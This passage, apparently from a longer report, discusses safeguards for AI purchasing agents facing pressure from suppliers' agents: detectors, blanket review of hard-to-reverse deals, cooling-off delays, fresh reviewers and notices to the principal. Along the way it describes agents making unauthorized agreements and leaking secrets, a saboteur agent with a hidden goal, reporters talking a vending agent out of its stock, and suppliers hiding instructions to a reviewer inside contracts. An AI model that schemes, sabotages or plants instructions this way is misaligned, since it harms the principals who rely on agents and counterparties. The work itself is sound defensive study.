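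Stonewalling is closer to the problem of judging whether a refusal is genuine. A company would say its offer was final and that nobody could review it, though a review was available. It also ignored the agent's evidence, such as a valid receipt, until the agent asked for a review. Agents asked for a review in only 56 percent of these cases.

A program that followed simple rules succeeded in 92 percent of scenarios, compared with 75 percent for the best language model. It shared harmless evidence, revealed no secrets, asked for a review whenever it was told that an offer was final, and got its principal's approval where required. The program had an advantage because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were built, but it succeeded without having to judge whether the counterparty was behaving improperly.

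Liu also gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a software guard that blocked binding acts lacking the required consent. The guard prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements. It did not significantly raise the overall success rate, partly because it did not inspect messages and couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often software confuses hard bargainers with bad actors. Five AI agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, and one had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. In the main version, two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers. After each game, the agents updated how much they trusted one another, using one of three scoring methods.

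By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The worst-performing combination was Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring the other agents with a fixed list of measures. It ranked honest agents below the saboteur in about 10 percent of comparisons, and when it voted on a proposal from an agent it distrusted, that agent was usually an honest hard bargainer.

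These figures don't transfer easily to the parts order. The saboteur wanted to prevent a deal, whereas the supplier wants to force one. The agents also had several games to learn from, while a purchasing agent may meet a seller only once. And every group contained a saboteur, so the experiment can't show how often agents would accuse somebody when everyone was honest.

Recognizing the saboteur also helped little by itself. Agreement rates did not rise significantly when the agents received only their trust scores. When Grok 4.1 Fast agents also received instructions on how to use the scores, agreement rose by as much as 23 percentage points compared with agents that had no scores. A firm that relies on detection should therefore specify what happens after an alarm instead of leaving that to the agent.

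Another approach is to check messages against fixed rules during the negotiation, before they reach the other side. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that does this for Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between AI agents. In bargaining tests with two models and 30 trials per condition, the checks made results more consistent. Both models always reached a deal under a structured procedure, compared with about 97 and 93 percent of the time in free conversation. A third task, in which three parties divided goods, succeeded in only 4.2 percent of trials.

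The checks enforce a bargaining procedure but don't test for duress, so a correctly formatted acceptance of 140 would presumably pass. However, the manufacturer could add a rule that blocks any acceptance above the price in an existing contract. This would protect the manufacturer's contractual rights without requiring software to decide whether the supplier had made a threat.

### Treating every hard-to-reverse act alike

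The alternative to detection is to protect every deal that is hard to undo, whatever the counterparty said. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 purchases a year, five of them under improper pressure. About 500 of the purchases are hard to undo, including four of those five. A reviewer spends 20 minutes on each purchase that a rule stops.

| Rule | Pressured deals stopped | Honest deals stopped | Review time |
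|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every hard-to-reverse purchase | 4 of 5 | 496 | 167 hours |
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 4 of 5 | 100 | 35 hours |
| Detector with 5% false alarms | 4 of 5 | 500 | 168 hours |
| Detector with 1% false alarms, after suppliers adapt | 2 of 5 | 100 | 34 hours |

Even the good detector's alarms are false 96 percent of the time, because improper pressure is so rare. It still saves 132 hours of review, worth about 7,900 at 60 an hour. But if suppliers learn to avoid it and two more bad deals get through, costing 40,000 each, the firm loses about ten times what it saved. Suppliers can't avoid the broader rule by rewording a message, because the wording doesn't change whether a payment is final.

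The broader rule also tends to miss the less serious cases. The fifth deal gets through because it is easy to reverse, so the owner can still cancel it after discovering the pressure. A supplier could try to disguise a firm commitment as a cancellable one, perhaps by burying a cancellation fee in the terms. People may also disagree about which acts belong in the class, as the low agreement over Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility labels suggests.

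Stopping 496 honest purchases also causes delays and missed bargains. The clearance sale would be among those stopped because it allows no returns, and the manufacturer would lose 30,000 if nobody reviewed it before five o'clock. A firm could stop fewer purchases by exempting those below a certain value, though suppliers might then split their orders to stay under the limit.

A firm can also combine the two approaches by letting a detector add safeguards but never remove them. The broader rule would still cover every final payment, and the detector might send even an easily cancelled order to the owner if the supplier had threatened to break a contract. A supplier that fooled the detector would be no better off than under the broader rule alone.

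A good test of detection would pair negotiations in which the supplier's messages are identical but the facts differ. The supplier would have a contract to deliver at 100 in one negotiation and owe nothing in the other. A detector that relies only on wording would classify both the same way and get one wrong. Other pairs would keep the facts the same and change the wording from blunt to polite. Researchers would need at least 300 honest negotiations without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1 percent.

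They should then let a supplier's agent practice against the detector, because testing on a fixed set of messages would overstate how well the detector works. They should also give the detector and the broader rule the same number of reviews and compare the total losses from bad deals, missed bargains and stopped production. If the detector still leads to smaller losses after the supplier's agent has practiced, firms have good reason to let signs of pressure trigger their safeguards.

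Someone also has to decide which test cases count as duress. Several contract lawyers could label them independently, but they won't always agree. The judges in *Austin* had a full trial record and still split four to three.

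## Does waiting help an agent that does not calm down?

A mandatory delay covers every deal of a given kind, so nobody has to decide whether the supplier was making a threat or driving a hard bargain. But lawmakers designed cooling-off periods for people, assuming that a buyer's excitement or embarrassment fades once the salesman leaves, and that the buyer then compares prices or talks to somebody at home.

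A language model does not calm down while it waits, because it produces each reply from its instructions and the conversation so far. If that text is the same an hour later, each possible reply is as likely as it was before. Single replies can still differ because most systems choose words partly at random, but an agent that accepts an offer of 140 in 75 of 100 runs at noon will accept it in about 75 of 100 runs at one o'clock.

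Waiting can even do harm if the counterparty keeps writing to the agent. The reporters who persuaded a newsroom's vending agent to give up its stock could keep trying for as long as they wanted. A program should therefore hold back the counterparty's messages during the delay. Any benefit then has to come from what somebody does in the meantime.

### How people use cooling-off periods

American buyers seldom use their right to cancel. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses that must give customers three days to cancel. His research assistants called 1,875 businesses in 2010, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 155 that answered and gave customers written notice of this right, 35 percent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. By comparison, shoppers returned goods worth almost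 9 percent of American retail sales in 2012, though that figure includes unwanted gifts and some fraud.

Only about one business in nine took part, and sellers who use high-pressure tactics were probably less willing to answer. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern acknowledged that buyers may rarely use the right to cancel because sellers respond to it by offering better deals.

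Many buyers also learned nothing while they waited. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission, which found nobody who had used the three-day right to cancel. Most buyers were happy with their purchases, but about 82 percent had not received the goods when the three days ended.

Sovern adds several psychological explanations. People grow attached to things they own, and possibly to things they only expect to own. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave some people a mug and others a candy bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. People also tend to leave things as they are and dislike admitting a mistake.

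Software can avoid some of this, since a program can track every cancellation deadline and has no pride to protect. But the agent's acceptance and any reasons it gave stay in the conversation, and a model that rereads them may just continue its earlier argument.

A prompt from somebody else seems to help people more than time does. Among the sellers in Sovern's study who gave only a written notice, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also told buyers aloud that they could cancel. One seller avoided the subject because raising it might "induce a cancellation". Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* reports a similar pattern from research at Deakin University. Customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative seemed better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked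 whether they still wanted to opt in.

### What happens while a bank holds the money

Banks and investment advisers use delays differently, because someone is supposed to act while the money is held. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* presented longer payment holds as time for banks to investigate and "break the spell" of a fraudster.

The best measurements come from the United States, where 30 states had adopted versions of a 2016 model law by 2020. The law lets brokers and investment advisers act when they suspect that somebody is exploiting an older client. They can hold a payout for 15 to 25 days at most and discuss their concerns with a trusted contact. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022) used the states' different adoption dates to estimate the law's effect.

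Financial firms' reports of elder abuse fell after adoption. Financial crimes against older people also fell in police data, which makes it less likely that advisers had just stopped filing reports. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published study, puts the fall at 15 percent of the average level and reports no rise in complaints against advisers.

The study can't separate the effect of the hold from that of the phone call. Alabama's chief securities official told the researchers that firms there handle nine in ten cases by reaching the trusted contact and use the hold as a last resort. Deterrence may also explain part of the fall, since a relative planning a theft may reconsider after hearing that the adviser can call someone. The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated, which fits the idea that many victims had no one to question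 the payment.

British figures are harder to interpret. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that the monthly value of scams in which victims authorize the payment themselves was about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. British banks were allowed to hold payments longer from October 2024, but a new rule also began to make them reimburse most victims, and they responded with many measures at once. One firm introduced new fraud models, clearer warnings and a system for holding riskier payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, but nobody can tell how much of that difference came from the holds.

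Some fraud victims have plenty of time and still don't recover their judgment. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realize what is happening. The fraudster can keep talking to them between payments. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to interrupt a scam.

### Longer reasoning by the same agent

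The simplest way to use a delay is to have the same agent think for longer. This can help if the agent has the right facts but has made a mistake, such as comparing a price per part with a price per box. It is less likely to help against a lie, because the agent will reason carefully from a false premise. More reasoning can also make things worse. In Cuvin, Zhu and Yang's tests of manipulative websites, models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible to manipulation.

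*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce, tested a structured form of reflection. Two agents haggled over a car. They had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and each had private preferences among them. An agent scored 0 for a deal at its walk-away point and 1 for its ideal deal. In some runs, both agents had to write a plan before every offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return and the package they would propose.

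The plans made individual offers look more strategic without making the deals better. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent with plans, though with 100 runs in each group this could be chance. In the deals they reached, the buyer's average score went from 0.73 to 0.70 and the seller's from 0.44 to 0.46. The agents left about as much value unclaimed as they did without plans. When neither agent knew the other's priorities, 5 percent of talks failed with or without plans. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, also showed no clear gain.

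One exchange shows how two reasonable proposals can bring a buyer and seller no closer to agreement. The buyer offered a 15 percent down payment if the seller would allow $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied by offering to add accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

Nobody made threats in these negotiations, and both agents were told that reaching a deal was important. The models also reasoned before replying even when they had no plan to fill in, so the experiment tested the form of their reasoning more than its length. Still, a firm shouldn't take a tidy written justification as evidence that its agent bargained well.

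A firm could instead put the same offer to its agent five times and accept only if all five runs agree. If each run accepts a bad offer 75 percent of the time, all five will accept it about 24 percent of the time. A good offer that each run accepts 95 percent of the time would be accepted by all five 77 percent of the time. But this works only if the agent's answer to the same offer varies between runs. If it always accepts three quarters of the bad offers and always refuses the rest, four more runs won't screen out any of the bad offers it accepts. The runs take seconds or minutes, so this method hardly needs a delay.

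### A fresh reviewer

Another option is to hand the decision to a fresh instance, a separate run of a model that starts with an empty conversation. It would see the proposed terms, the existing contract, the stock count and the owner's instructions, but none of the supplier's messages. Neither the supplier's pleading and insults nor the first agent's earlier concessions could influence it.

Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on deals made under pressure, but Smith and colleagues' experiments suggest hiding the messages from the reviewing agent, because lies worked well on reviewing agents that could read the messages.

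A reviewer that knows nothing about the conversation may reject a fair request, because the contract and the new price alone won't show whether the supplier's steel costs really have risen. The manufacturer's software could pass on the claim in a fixed form, such as "supplier reports steel up 40 percent", next to a published price it looks up itself. The software should not ask the first agent for a summary, because an agent that believed a lie will probably repeat it as fact. The contract terms also need care, since a supplier could hide an instruction to the reviewer in a long contract.

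Even a number alone might sway the reviewer. In the Salesforce study, the final price of a sedan was tied much more closely to the first price either side proposed than to how much the agents cared about price. A cautious manufacturer could have the reviewer state the most it would pay before showing it the figure of 140.

This resembles the independent legal advice that English banks ask for when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. The solicitor sees her without her husband, just as the reviewer works without the supplier's messages. But the solicitor is also independent because he owes his duty to her, she can sue him for bad advice, and his training differs from hers. The manufacturer can arrange something like this duty by choosing the reviewer itself, instead of using one from the supplier or from a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale. But if the reviewer is a second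 copy of the purchasing agent's model, it has exactly the same training as the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent and the reviewer each judge the same 100 bad offers and each accept 30, so the reviewer is 70 percent accurate. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's, it will stop about 21 of the agent's 30 mistakes, but if both make the same errors, it will stop none. A firm should therefore measure how often a reviewer rejects the bad offers its agent accepted, and ignore its accuracy on the rest.

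A model from another developer should share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but it may still share some. The models that Smith and colleagues tested differed widely in how they handled threats, but all of them often fell for lies. Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers running on Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-R1 both gave things away without getting much in return. As buyers, Qwen3 tended to hold back what the seller wanted, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to grant it. All these models were reading the other side's messages, so the results are only weak evidence of how much a reviewer's errors would overlap with the agent's.

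The reviewer also needs more power than a solicitor. A solicitor advises the wife but leaves the decision to her, and a purchasing agent that has just read twenty demands may ignore good advice. Sarker and colleagues' negotiating agents gained little from trust scores until they also received instructions on how to use them. Letting the reviewer block the deal or send it to the owner would be safer.

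### New information

Waiting can change an agent's answer if it changes what the agent knows, and sometimes waiting alone is enough to do this. Suppose the supplier says that another customer will take the parts in ten minutes. If the parts are still for sale at 140 the next morning, the agent has good reason to doubt the supplier's other claims.

Other facts take some work to find. Software can look up the price of steel in seconds, and a rival's sales agent may quote within minutes, but a small foundry whose owner answers his own email may need until the next day. The delay only needs to be long enough for the slowest useful answer to arrive.

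Knowing more doesn't reliably get an agent a better deal, though. The Salesforce researchers gave some agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The agents understood the list and often restated it correctly in their reasoning. But when only the seller had it, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 percent. The seller seems to have mostly used the list to accommodate the buyer, without asking for enough in return.

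A rival quote is much easier to use than a list of preferences because it requires no strategy. If another seller offers the same part for 108 with delivery by Wednesday, a few lines of ordinary code can reject an offer of 140. This is safer than relying on the agent to compare offers, since the customers' agents in Microsoft's simulated market strongly favored whichever proposal arrived first.

If the search finds no other seller, the agent at least knows that its position is weak, and its records may help prove duress later. But the price is still 140, and somebody has to decide whether to pay it.

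### Notice to the principal

The evidence from people most strongly supports contacting somebody outside the pressured conversation. Advisers in Alabama call a trusted contact, and British bank staff call the customer. For an AI agent, the natural person to contact is the principal, who has not read the supplier's messages and may know things that are not in any file.

A little evidence also comes from software. When Liu blocked one agent's binding actions unless its simulated principal had consented, nearly all unauthorized agreements stopped. A real principal could give bad answers or none, and the test did not measure this.

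The wording of the notice probably matters. If it says "Your agent has agreed to 140, and you can cancel until noon", the owner has to act to stop the purchase, which Sovern's buyers rarely did. With "Do you want to pay 140?", the software can treat silence as a refusal. For cheap purchases that are easy to return, the first version is good enough and interrupts the owner less.

The notice also has to reach the right person. Under the American model law, an adviser who suspects that the trusted contact is the thief does not have to notify that contact. A supplier could try to redirect the notice by telling the agent that the owner is traveling and giving a new number for approvals. The software should use only contact details that the owner entered before the negotiation began.

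### An experiment to compare them

One experiment could test all four uses. Researchers would let purchasing agents negotiate with a supplier's agent until each was about to accept an offer. They would then save each conversation and put identical copies through different treatments, which no study of human shoppers can do. Human owners would remember offers they had already seen, so the researchers would assign offers to owners at random.

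| Group | What happens before the acceptance counts | What the group would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Nothing | The losses to improve on |
| Empty delay | The same agent answers again a day later | Whether time has any effect of its own |
| Longer reasoning | The same agent gets a larger budget for thinking | Whether thought helps without new facts |
| Fresh reviewer, same model | A new instance sees only terms and records | The effect of removing the messages |
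| Fresh reviewer, another developer's model | The new model sees the same documents | The cost of shared training |
| New information | The agent receives rival quotes and published prices | The value of facts |
| Notice to the principal | A person decides from a short notice | The value of an outside human |

The group given an empty delay should match the group given no delay, which makes the empty delay a useful check on the experiment. It needs two versions, one in which the agent gets no sign that time has passed and one in which it reads a note saying that a day has gone by. The note is new input and might change some answers by itself, because models learn from human writing, in which people often change their minds after sleeping on a decision.

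The offers should include both fair and exploitative ones, and some of the fair ones should really expire during the delay. Otherwise waiting would appear to have no downside. Some suppliers should also carry out their threats, so that a reviewer that refuses everything is penalized for the stoppages it causes.

Each group's score would be the losses it avoids, minus the cost of the review and the profit from good deals it loses. As with any delay, the result depends heavily on how common bad offers are. If half the offers in the experiment were bad, almost any reviewer would look worthwhile, so the researchers should recalculate the scores for realistic rates of bad offers.

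If each group faced different offers, reliably detecting a fall in acceptance from 60 to 50 percent would take roughly 400 exploitative offers per group. Comparing the groups on copies of the same conversations would probably take fewer. The supplier's agent should also practice against each safeguard, because it might learn to move its persuasion from the messages into the contract, where a fresh reviewer would read it.

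The group with human owners would be the most expensive and the easiest to get wrong. A volunteer who reads one notice in a quiet laboratory will be more careful than a manager who gets forty a day. The owners should therefore receive the notices at work, mixed in with routine ones, for at least several weeks.
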